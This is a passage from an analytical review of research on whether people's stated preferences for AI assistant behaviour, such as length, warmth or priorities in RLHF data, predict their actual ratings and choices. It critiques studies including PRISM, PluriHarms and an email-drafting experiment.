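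Later studies differ on which method is better. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, both score and compare paintings. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement, comparisons reached 0.795 and scores 0.697. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Comparisons avoid the problem that one expert's 4 may be another's 3.

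But comparisons can also magnify irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had AI models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges changed their preference about 35% of the time when comparing the two answers and 9% when scoring each separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score at least 84% of the time but called a tie in no more than 7.3% of comparisons. People may be harder to distract, and even among AI judges the advantage of scoring may depend on the task. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found neither method consistently better.

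These results are compatible, because agreement is not the same as accuracy. Five judges who all fall for a confident tone will agree perfectly.

### Answers without a preference behind them

People can also answer a question when they have no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when researchers later repeated a political question. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*.

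Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the data behind preference fine-tuning often has this problem. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference fine-tuning.) They sort people's responses into four classes, each with its own remedy:

- **Non-attitude:** the person has no preference and answers because someone asked. Developers should drop the response or give it less weight.
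- **Constructed preference:** the person forms a preference on the spot, as Slovic described. Developers should ask better questions and interpret the answers with caution.
- **Measurement artifact:** the task went wrong, for instance because the person didn't read the text. Developers should fix the task or screen the participants.
- **Genuine preference:** the person has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one. Developers can train on it.

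To tell these apart, the researchers propose asking the same question again later, reworded or with the options reordered. For a choice between two options, consistency is the share of repeats that get the same answer. On a 100-point scale, they suggest counting answers within about 15 points of each other as consistent. They also propose checking whether a person's answers to different questions about the same value fit together. None of these tests would reveal that two people understand "helpful" differently, say as informative and as kind, if each uses their own meaning consistently.

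The researchers tested consistency over time with PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as genuine. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which might seem balanced one time and evasive the next. An answer that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1.

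This classification relies heavily on the researchers' judgement. They looked for non-attitudes where they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores, so unsurprisingly all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that class. Some of these scores may instead reflect a preference that depends on the alternatives, as with Hsee's dictionaries. At the start of each conversation, PRISM participants rated up to four answers to the same message, so someone might give a plain greeting 100 beside poor replies and 10 beside better ones. The researchers also examined only inconsistent ratings, so 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are.

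In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). To study differences in wording, Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in this set and judged three to be equivalent. On those three, 70.8% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The rate of large gaps was 24% for the reactor pair and 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Wording seems to matter more when people are less sure what they are judging.

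The paper's broader figures need more caution. It counts 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms as inconsistent, but rating two different things differently is not inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved virtually identical answers, and in four of the seven PluriHarms pairs the researchers themselves thought one request was worse than the other.

Studies that deliberately repeat a question give a cleaner estimate of how often people change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues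 asked 404 people over at least three sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. On average, people changed their answers to repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. In both studies, people were least consistent when the choice was close. The classic experiments on bets also found reversals in close choices.

### Does filtering remove noise or dissent?

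Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Whether the new verdicts are better depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency.

They didn't use repeated or reworded questions for this. Three AI models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in general:

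inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the person's ratings of the same size

A ratio far below 1 means the person rates requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the ratings.

Requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues designed theirs to range from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, see five requests about privacy in order of severity. Ana gives them 90, 90, 95, 90 and 95, a variance of 6. Ben gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. If five ratings picked at random from either person would have a variance of about 800, Ana's ratio is about 0.01 and Ben's is 1. Ben counts as inconsistent, even though his ratings follow the severity of the requests exactly and he might give the same ones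 next week.

This could help explain why the more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average, and why inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with a person's mean harm rating. Someone who treats every request on a sensitive theme as dangerous gets a low ratio and a high mean. Careless clicking would also produce a ratio near 1, so some of the people a filter removes may well have given meaningless ratings, but nobody can tell them from people like Ben by the ratio alone.

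The effect of filtering is also smaller than the headline figures of 13 points and 18.6%. The 13 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, so dropping the inconsistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts (28 of 150), but only the first count measures the effect of keeping just the consistent raters.

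Some of what the filter removes is probably a real minority view. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to rate requests as less harmful, while people with more experience of online toxicity rated them as more harmful. Adapting safety models to the individual also improved their predictions of ratings, which would be hard to explain if individual differences were only noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict who is inconsistent, so their filter wouldn't exclude an obvious social group. But lenient raters can be a minority in every group, and a filter that tends to remove them still reduces their influence. Their paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

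A fairer filter would have people rate exactly the same request more than once. Someone who rates it 20 and later 90 has given at least one rating that a developer should doubt. Someone who rates it 20 both times, when most people say 80, either disagrees with the majority or understands "harmful" differently. Even this filter is imperfect, because people sometimes change their answer after thinking harder. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over time, while others seemed to vary at random. They argue that an AI should respond differently to these kinds of change.

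### The order of the options

Ghafouri and colleagues define a test for order effects, but their main experiments deal with time and wording. Other evidence on order is mixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, checked for order effects in a survey where PRISM participants had rated the importance of various AI qualities on 100-point scales. The survey shuffled the items for each person, and an item's position shifted its rating by at most 1.4 points, with no significant effect overall. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, people who had to choose between two AI policy proposals picked the one listed first 55.8% of the time.

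The difference between the tasks may explain this. People can rate each quality on its own scale without thinking about the others, and most will call accuracy important wherever it appears in the list. Choosing between two packages of policies is harder, and someone who can't decide may just take the first. Choosing from a list of AI personalities is more like the policy choice, so order could matter more for presets than for sliders. The average shift of 1.4 points could hide larger shifts in opposite directions, but it suggests that the order of the items would hardly mislead a developer about what users want as a group. Even the larger order effect, about 6 points above an even split, is small beside the 40-point gap that defaults produced in the organ donation experiment, so a designer who wants to know what users prefer should worry about the preselected option before the order of the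 list.

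## Do stated priorities predict which AI answers people reward?

People can answer every version of a question the same way and still be wrong about what they will like. The job applicant may sincerely say that accuracy matters most in an assistant, then rate the longest answer highest. To check for this, researchers need to ask people what matters to them and then see how the same people judge particular cases. Three recent studies did this, one on chatbot answers, one on help with emails and one on fiction.

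### Knowing what you like and knowing why

People may often be wrong about which qualities lead them to reward an AI answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain a choice, they tend to rely on a theory of what would normally influence someone. That explanation can be correct, but it will be wrong if the real influence is one that nobody would suspect. In one test, summarized in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, passers-by judged articles of clothing laid out in a row. They picked the right-most article far more often than the others, even though the researchers randomized the order. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

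Researchers still argue over how much follows from this. Johansson, Hall and colleagues, who ran the study that secretly swapped people's photographs, wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that the legacy of *Telling More Than We Can Know* was mixed, because other researchers kept citing it but nobody was continuing its experiments. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who took the clothing study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says "I liked the fabric" may be describing their impression correctly, even if the fabric seemed nice because of the article's position.

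Similarly, someone who asks an AI assistant for informative answers may be right about the impression they want but not know which features of a text create it.

Psychologists describe this with the *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik originated and Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgement in 1955. In this model, people can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from cues they can observe. Someone reading an AI's account of Napoleon's campaign in Egypt rarely checks the dates. They notice that the answer is long, contains numbers and doesn't hedge, and conclude that it is informative. Researchers can estimate how much weight people give each cue by collecting many judgements of things whose cues vary, then compare these weights with the ones people report. Such studies have generally found that people have only partial insight into their own weights. But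 the two sets of weights may also match poorly because the person judged inconsistently, or because the researcher measured cues that have little to do with the quality the person had in mind.

### The PRISM dataset

The largest source of evidence on chatbots is PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people and began with a survey. Participants used 100-point sliders, with the numbers hidden, to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They also described in their own words how an AI should behave.

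Participants then held about six conversations, typically two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values and two on a controversial topic. They rated the models' opening answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. Afterwards, they rated how well that model's opening answer had done on the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

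PRISM therefore has a declared preference, a set of ratings and a stated reason for each person. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the priorities people stated in the survey and the reasons they gave later. One problem is that most people stated similar priorities. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 90 out of 100, so it is hard to tell users apart by their scores on these qualities. People disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect the user's own values, where the average was 54.

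The dataset also has limits that affect all work that uses it. The 21 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, date from 2023 and are several generations old. The researchers told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. Participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who completed the whole task in 70 minutes on average, so PRISM can't show what people come to like after weeks with one assistant. A follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026), brought back 530 of the participants two years later.

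### Length, which nobody asked about

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test whether people reward the qualities they call important. They analysed 29,347 opening answers that 1,396 of PRISM's participants had rated. A computer program measured twelve features of each answer. Seven were meant to match the seven qualities that appeared in both the survey and the later feedback. The other five were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive tone, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI".

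The basic model works roughly like this:

rating = average for the conversation + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

Each conversation has its own average, so the statistical model compares only answers to the same message, rated by the same person. This keeps a generous rater or an easy question from distorting the weights. The model effect accounts for some chatbots being better overall, and the position effect accounts for where the answer appeared on the screen.

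Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got about 5.6 more points out of 100. Relevance to the user's message came next at 3.7 points. Refusal language lowered ratings by 2.1 points, lists and headings raised them by 1.9, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference. The five features the survey left out explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven meant to match the survey.

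Participants may have had good reason to prefer longer answers. The median answer was 57 words long, so another 20 words can add a useful fact or a second point of view. People might feel differently about a 600-word answer that grows to 800. Length also seemed to affect how participants perceived the answers, since they tended to describe longer ones as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. The lens model would predict this if readers use length as a cue.

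The program's own measure of factuality, a count of numbers and capitalized words per 100 words, did much worse. It was almost unrelated to how factual people thought an answer was. The number of cautionary phrases was also almost unrelated to how safe an answer seemed. The measures of coherence and of multiple viewpoints did better.

### Do priorities change the weights?

If declared preferences are informative, people who call a quality important should reward it more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each person's weight depend on what they had said in the survey:

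person's weight = average weight + γ × stated importance

If γ is zero, a person's stated priorities don't predict what they reward. Since most people rated nearly everything as important, the researchers measured importance relative to each person's own average. Someone who gave 95 to safety and 80 to everything else counts as prioritizing safety. The researchers had to leave out the 33 people who gave every quality the same rating, because they have no priorities by this measure.

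The result depended heavily on how the researchers measured the qualities. They tried three ways:

- **Text measure:** a single feature that the program could compute from the answer, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety.
- **Combined cues:** all twelve features together, weighted by how well they predicted what people said they perceived.
- **Reputation:** how other participants had, on average, rated the model behind the answer on that quality. The person giving the rating never saw this.

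For the text measures, γ averaged 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.42 for the combined cues and 0.93 for reputation. With all three in the same statistical model, the figures were 0.00, 0.33 and 0.85. People who said they cared about safety, for instance, tended to favour AI models that other people found safe, but they didn't favour answers with more cautionary phrases.

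The effect of reputation seems to be more than a general liking for good models. Such a liking could plausibly have explained it, because models that did well on one quality usually did well on all of them (the average correlation was 0.92). To check, the researchers mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing each person's priority on safety with the models' reputation for creativity, and the average γ fell to −0.06. When they removed each model's overall reputation and kept only its particular strengths and weaknesses, γ was still clearly positive at 0.29.

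Even so, an effect of 0.93 is small. If one person prioritizes a quality one standard deviation more than another does, they give less than one extra point out of 100 to a model whose reputation for it is one standard deviation better. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. In the statistical model with all three measures, the effect was strongest for helpfulness and fluency, and not distinguishable from zero for creativity or for reflecting the user's values. People disagreed most in the survey about that last quality, so their declared preferences about it could have been the most useful to a developer.

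### A request for shorter answers

The survey had no question about length, but some participants brought it up in their written comments after a conversation. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect these comments and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. They then checked whether these requests predicted later ratings.

People who had more often asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length. The researchers scored each person by taking the share of their earlier conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracting the share with a request for longer ones. Moving from zero to one on this score lowered the weight on length by 3.5 points. The average weight was about 5.6, so someone who had asked for shorter answers every time would, by this arithmetic, still reward length a little. When the researchers counted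 requests from all of a person's other conversations, including later ones, the drop was 6.2 points, which would cancel the usual reward for length. Few people were near that extreme, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The relative priorities from the survey didn't help predict the weight on length, with or without these requests. So the researchers learned something from a short comment about an observable feature that they didn't learn from seven sliders about general qualities.

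This analysis calls for caution, partly because the researchers added it after seeing that length mattered in the data. An independent coder found that the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests, and that roughly a quarter of the comments they flagged weren't requests. Oddly, a request had no detectable link with the ratings in the same conversation, perhaps because people rated the opening answers first and commented on the whole conversation later. The requests also came from people who had just read several answers, whereas a new user who ticks "concise" on a settings page has much less to go on.

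People also gave reasons for each choice, and those who said they chose an answer because it was helpful had usually also rated it as helpful. But their reasons were only very weakly related to the features that the program measured, including length. This fits the more charitable interpretation of the clothing study. People could report their impression of an answer, but their reports were little help in identifying what in the text went with that impression.

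### Predicting the next choice

A developer might not care why priorities and ratings are related, as long as asking users about their priorities leads to better answers. Chen and colleagues therefore used a model to predict which of two answers to the same message a person had rated higher, in conversations the model hadn't seen.

A pooled model was right for 65.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then added people's survey answers to the model in four ways, and none detectably improved its accuracy. Combining the priority sliders with the text measures lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points, and combining the sliders with the models' reputations raised it by 0.02 points.

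The original pooled model, which represents people in general, predicted 658 of 1,000 pairs correctly. The most useful personal information was people's comments about features such as length, which added 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair per 1,000. A person's taste for particular AI models added the same amount, but with more uncertainty. Switching to a more flexible pooled model added 1.11 points, or about eleven pairs per 1,000.

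Past ratings did no better than stated priorities here, so the result doesn't show that users can't say what they want. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from their other conversations, accuracy fell by 0.02 points. People did differ in what they wanted. The weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, so someone one standard deviation below average would hardly care about length, while someone one above would care almost twice as much as the average person. But six conversations were too few to tell where a participant fell in that range. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02, and simulations showed that the correlation would be almost as low even if the differences were real.

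Ratings were also hard to predict from the sliders because they covered qualities that nearly everybody wants, and the model had to turn a priority such as factuality into a choice between two 50-word answers. A setting for warmth or brevity is closer to something users can see in the text. PRISM doesn't test whether such settings would predict ratings better, but the result for length comments suggests that some might.

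### When people want help with an email

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, make a stronger claim about self-knowledge. They studied when people want an AI to offer to draft an email, rather than which draft people prefer. Fifty people who handle email at work imagined being project managers at a large technology company. Each read 15 pairs of short descriptions of incoming emails and chose the email in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft the reply, making 750 choices in total.

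There were 16 emails, one for every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important sender or a less important one, and routine or novel. From the choices, the researchers gave each email a strength π, so that the chance of people choosing email i over email j is:

P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

An email with a strength of 0.6 should beat one with a strength of 0.3 two times out of three. The correlation with these strengths was about 0.60 for effort, 0.24 for both sender and type, and about zero for urgency. Yet when participants ranked the four features by importance at the end, urgency came first.

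To estimate what this mistake would cost, the researchers compared three simple rules for predicting the choices. Each rule gives fixed weights to the four features:

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

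Based on these figures, a designer would do better to ignore users' stated priorities than to follow them. Lai and colleagues call the result a "complete preference inversion", in which urgency ranks first among stated priorities but last in behavior, while effort shows the opposite pattern.

The rankings don't support that description. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, where 1 is the most important, so they nearly tied for first place. Since the four ranks add up to 10, sender and type must have averaged about 2.9 between them. Participants were right to rank effort well ahead of both, but wrong to rank urgency about as high as effort.

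The rule based on rankings makes this mistake worse. It gives urgency 40% of the weight and effort 30%, as if everyone had agreed on the order. Scoring each feature by its average rank, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last, would instead give urgency 29%, effort 28%, and the other two an average of about 21% each. These weights are much closer to equal than to the 40-30-20-10 rule, which performed worst. Even that rule did worse than equal weights by only nine choices out of 750.

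The rule based on choices has the opposite problem, because its weights come from the same data the researchers used to test it. Scaling the correlations of 0.60, 0.24 and 0.24 to add up to 100% gives about 55%, 22.5% and 22.5%. All 750 choices went into those correlations, and the paper describes no test of the rule on new choices. The advantage may be modest because there are so few weights to set, but 61.3% is probably too high.

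The paper's machine learning models give a fairer estimate of how much accuracy is lost by relying on people's rankings, since the researchers tested them on choices left out of training. The best model predicted 60.5% of choices correctly, which was still significantly better than the rule based on rankings. Logistic regression, which also learns one weight per feature, got 58.0%. Relying on rankings is therefore probably less accurate, but the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about three percentage points.

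Urgency may still have mattered. With only 16 emails, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a value near zero doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Each combination of features had just one email, and some were odd tests of drafting help. One of the urgent, easy emails was a request to resend a presentation, and another was a request for a quick yes or no, so an AI couldn't do much drafting however tight the deadline. Participants also didn't write emails, see drafts or face real deadlines. An imaginary deadline isn't stressful, and people might rely on an AI more when they actually have ten minutes left.

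Lai and colleagues also point out that 20% of the explanations people gave right after a choice mentioned urgency, compared with 66% of their reflections at the end. They take this as a sign that people exaggerate urgency in hindsight, perhaps because stressful emails are easier to remember or because a deadline is a more respectable reason than avoiding work. But the final reflections covered 2.8 themes on average, compared with 1.0 for the explanations. If every theme had become more common in proportion, urgency would have reached about 56% anyway. Still, people kept mentioning urgency when their choices showed no sign of it, which gives some support to Nisbett and Wilson.

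### Readers' tastes in fiction

Fiction ought to be a good case for asking people what they like, because tastes differ so much and many readers have thought about theirs. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 people about how often and why they read, their favourite genres, and the importance of twelve qualities such as a gripping plot or rich language. Each person then chose between two extracts 100 times. The extracts were about 150 words long and came from old novels, modern fiction, poetry, online stories and AI models. People who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

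A model trained on a reader's own choices predicted 75.8% of their other choices, while the best model based on stated tastes predicted 62% to 63%. Chung and colleagues conclude that developers with enough resources should learn from readers' choices instead of asking about their tastes.

But the 75.8% is probably inflated. The researchers trained the model in ten rounds, tested it after each round and kept the best result. Each test had at most ten choices, so some rounds will do well by luck. If ten models guessed at random and independently, the best would get about 7.4 out of 10 on average. The ten versions of one model resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could account for a good part of the gap. A simpler model that also used each reader's own choices, but didn't involve picking the best round, got about 62%, which is no better than the result from stated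 tastes.

It is equally unclear how much the tastes readers stated in the survey helped, if at all. The best model that used them also learned what readers like in general, and the paper doesn't report how well those general preferences alone would predict an individual's choices.

Some survey answers did match readers' choices. In one group of nine readers who made similar choices, all nine had said they liked crime, mysteries or thrillers, and they tended to choose extracts with more suspense. But many of the other questions had little to do with the task. A developer who knows that someone reads to relax and to learn about the world can infer almost nothing about which of two paragraphs that person would prefer. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not have been comprehensive enough, and that 60 readers may be too few for a model to learn how stated tastes relate to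 choices.

### What could explain the gap

Poor self-knowledge would undermine declared preferences more than the other explanations would, and the email experiment is the best evidence for it here. Participants emphasized urgency when stating their preferences, but their choices didn't reflect that emphasis. PRISM offers less support than it first seems to. Its participants never said length was unimportant, because they weren't asked about it, and those who raised it themselves were on average right about whether they preferred longer or shorter answers. Participants' stated priorities also weakly matched the reputations of the models they preferred.

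Comparing two lists of weights isn't enough to test self-knowledge properly, because people may not choose by weighing every feature. Someone who always picks the email that takes most effort, and looks at the sender only to break ties, isn't weighing four features. A rule with fixed percentages could misrepresent both their choices and an accurate description of them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues developed a method that allows for different strategies. It uses people's choices to infer how they made them, then scores each person's own account against the result. Nobody has yet applied it to preferences about AI answers.

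Mismatched measures explain more of the PRISM results. A person who wants factual answers isn't asking for capitalized words, so not rewarding them doesn't show a lack of self-knowledge. Stated priorities matched ratings better when the measures were closer to what people perceived. But this explanation is also uncertain, because reputation averages many people's opinions, which makes it less noisy than the text measures. A less noisy measure will show a stronger relationship even if it is no closer to what the person meant. The combined cues were supposed to link the text measures to reputation, but they predicted people's perceptions only weakly.

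Preferences may also vary with the task. In PRISM, length counted for more when the user had written a long message or chosen a controversial topic. The weight a person gave to length varied about as much between their own conversations as it did between people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of someone who cares about safety but never has a conversation where it comes up. The applicant might likewise want a short answer about a company's dress code and a long one about the cover letter. That wouldn't make their request for brevity wrong, but one setting couldn't cover both tasks. If this explanation is right, letting users set a different preference for each kind of task would help more than asking them again or more carefully.

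Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask people which qualities and which concrete features they want in answers, then have them rate answers that vary independently in length and content. If requests for short answers predicted ratings but requests for "informative" ones didn't, the wording of the question would be the likely problem. If both predicted ratings for some tasks but not others, preferences would depend on the task. If neither did, even with good measures and enough ratings from each person, poor self-knowledge would be the best remaining explanation.

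## Do first preferences survive weeks of use?

The studies of chatbots, emails and fiction all compared what people said with their judgements of texts they had just read. A saved setting has to suit someone for much longer. If the job applicant asks for warm answers in the first week of a search, they are also predicting that they will want them in the fifth, when the encouragement will no longer be new and several employers may have said no.

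### Choosing a thing and living with it

*Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. In the paper's example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

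People with normal memories can make a milder version of this mistake. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the *peak-end rule*, which says that people remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last. For the 21 people who clearly felt the change, pain fell from 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale during the extra half-minute. If 8.5 was their worst pain, the rule gives a remembered pain of 8.5 for the shorter trial and about 6.5 for the longer one.

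Users' evaluations of an assistant therefore depend on when a company asks for them. It could add up ratings collected after every conversation, or ask once at the end of the month how the whole month was. An assistant that was tiresome for three weeks and brilliant on the last day might score much higher on the single question. This extrapolates from experiments that used short episodes, which people experienced passively.

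People also make mistakes when they look ahead. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argued that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They called this *projection bias*, and its simplest form is:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

If α is 0, the prediction is accurate. If α is 1, the person assumes that they will always feel as they do now.

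Their clearest evidence is an experiment in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among people who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry again, 78% picked something unhealthy. Among those who were full and expected to be full, 26% did. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should have matched that 26%, but 42% of them picked an unhealthy snack. Among full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry, only 56% did, instead of 78%. Crudely treating these percentages as utilities gives an α of about 0.3 for the hungry people and 0.4 for the full ones. A later experiment, *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, measured the mistake in money. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry.

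Suppose the applicant opens the settings page on the evening of a rejection. On a bad day, an encouraging answer is worth 8 out of 10 to them, and on an ordinary day it is worth 2. A plain answer is worth 4 on any day. With α at 0.4, they predict that on an ordinary day encouragement will be worth:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4

That beats 4, so they turn warmth up, and then spend every ordinary day with answers that they value at 2.

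Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as one possible exception to the pattern. People expect to get used to it, but they tend to become more irritated by it. An assistant's verbal habits, such as opening every answer with a compliment, might also become more irritating over time.

Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people to predict how their liking for plain yogurt and a short piece of music would change, then had them eat the yogurt and hear the music every day for about a week. A pilot study used ice cream instead of yogurt. Most people expected to like these things less over time. According to Loewenstein and Schkade (1997), in *Wouldn't It Be Nice*, the ice cream eaters were right, but the yogurt eaters came to like the yogurt more, or at least to dislike it less. The change each person predicted had little or no correlation with the actual change.

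This is weaker evidence against declared preferences than it seems, because Kahneman and Snell also found that tastes were fairly stable. A person's first opinion of the yogurt was still informative a week later, even though their forecast of the change was not. Changes in liking are also harder to measure than liking itself, because subtracting one imperfect rating from another combines their errors, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The more useful lesson for AI settings may be that few people expect something plain, like the yogurt, to grow on them, so few would choose a plain assistant for that reason.

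Users may also choose differently because they choose several things at once. Loewenstein and Schkade describe students who picked snacks for three class meetings. The students chose more variety when they picked all three snacks on the first day than when they picked each on the day they ate it, and in later studies students regretted the switches. Someone who sets up a kitchen speaker, a study speaker and a phone in one afternoon might likewise give them three personalities and later wish they all had the same one.

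### Ideal partners and real ones

Psychologists have most thoroughly tested whether people like the qualities they say they want in research on romance. People describe what they want in a partner, and researchers check whether they are more attracted to real people who fit the description. A settings page relies on a similar assumption, that a few abstract words can predict how much someone will like something with many qualities at once.

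For *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel (2007) held speed-dating events for 163 students. Beforehand, the students rated how much they wanted a partner to be attractive, personable and likely to earn well. Each then met nine to thirteen people and rated them on the same qualities. The researchers used these ratings to measure how strongly each quality was associated with a student's romantic interest, and compared the result with that student's stated preferences.

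The students' stated preferences were reasonably stable but didn't predict whom they would like. Those who wanted a high earner before the event tended to want one a month later too (a correlation of 0.53). But of 72 correlations between stated and actual preferences, only three were significant, two positive and one negative. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in that many tests.

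The qualities that correlated with interest were much the same for men and women. The correlation for attractiveness was 0.43 for men and 0.46 for women. For both, it was about 0.3 for being personable and a little under 0.2 for earning prospects. A single model fitted to all the students would have predicted their interest better than their own stated preferences did.

But 163 students are too few to detect a weak relationship. A correlation had to reach about 0.15 to count as significant, and preferences estimated from a dozen dates are noisy, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Li, Yong and colleagues defend stated preferences for a different reason in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*. Sng, a co-author, argues in ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things* that speed-dating events lack people at the low end of the scale,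 such as men of low social status, and that people choose closer to their ideals when researchers include them. The same could be true of AI. A user who wants accuracy above all may not show it when choosing among three good assistants, but would stop using any that made up the address of an interview.

*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) covered 35 traits and 10,358 people in 43 countries, enough people to detect small effects. Because some qualities, such as kindness, are wanted by nearly everybody, the researchers subtracted each trait's average rating from individual ratings before comparing people's ideals with their partners. If the average importance rating is 9 for kindness and 6 for humour, someone who gives 9 and 8 differs from the average only in valuing humour more.

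People whose partners matched these distinctive wishes one standard deviation better felt 0.19 standard deviations more positive about their partners. The effect fell to 0.11 when the researchers controlled for how well the partner matched what people in general want. The effect was similar for people who had stated their ideals before the relationship began, so they weren't just adjusting their ideals to suit their partner. When the researchers tested specific traits one at a time, the average effect was 0.04.

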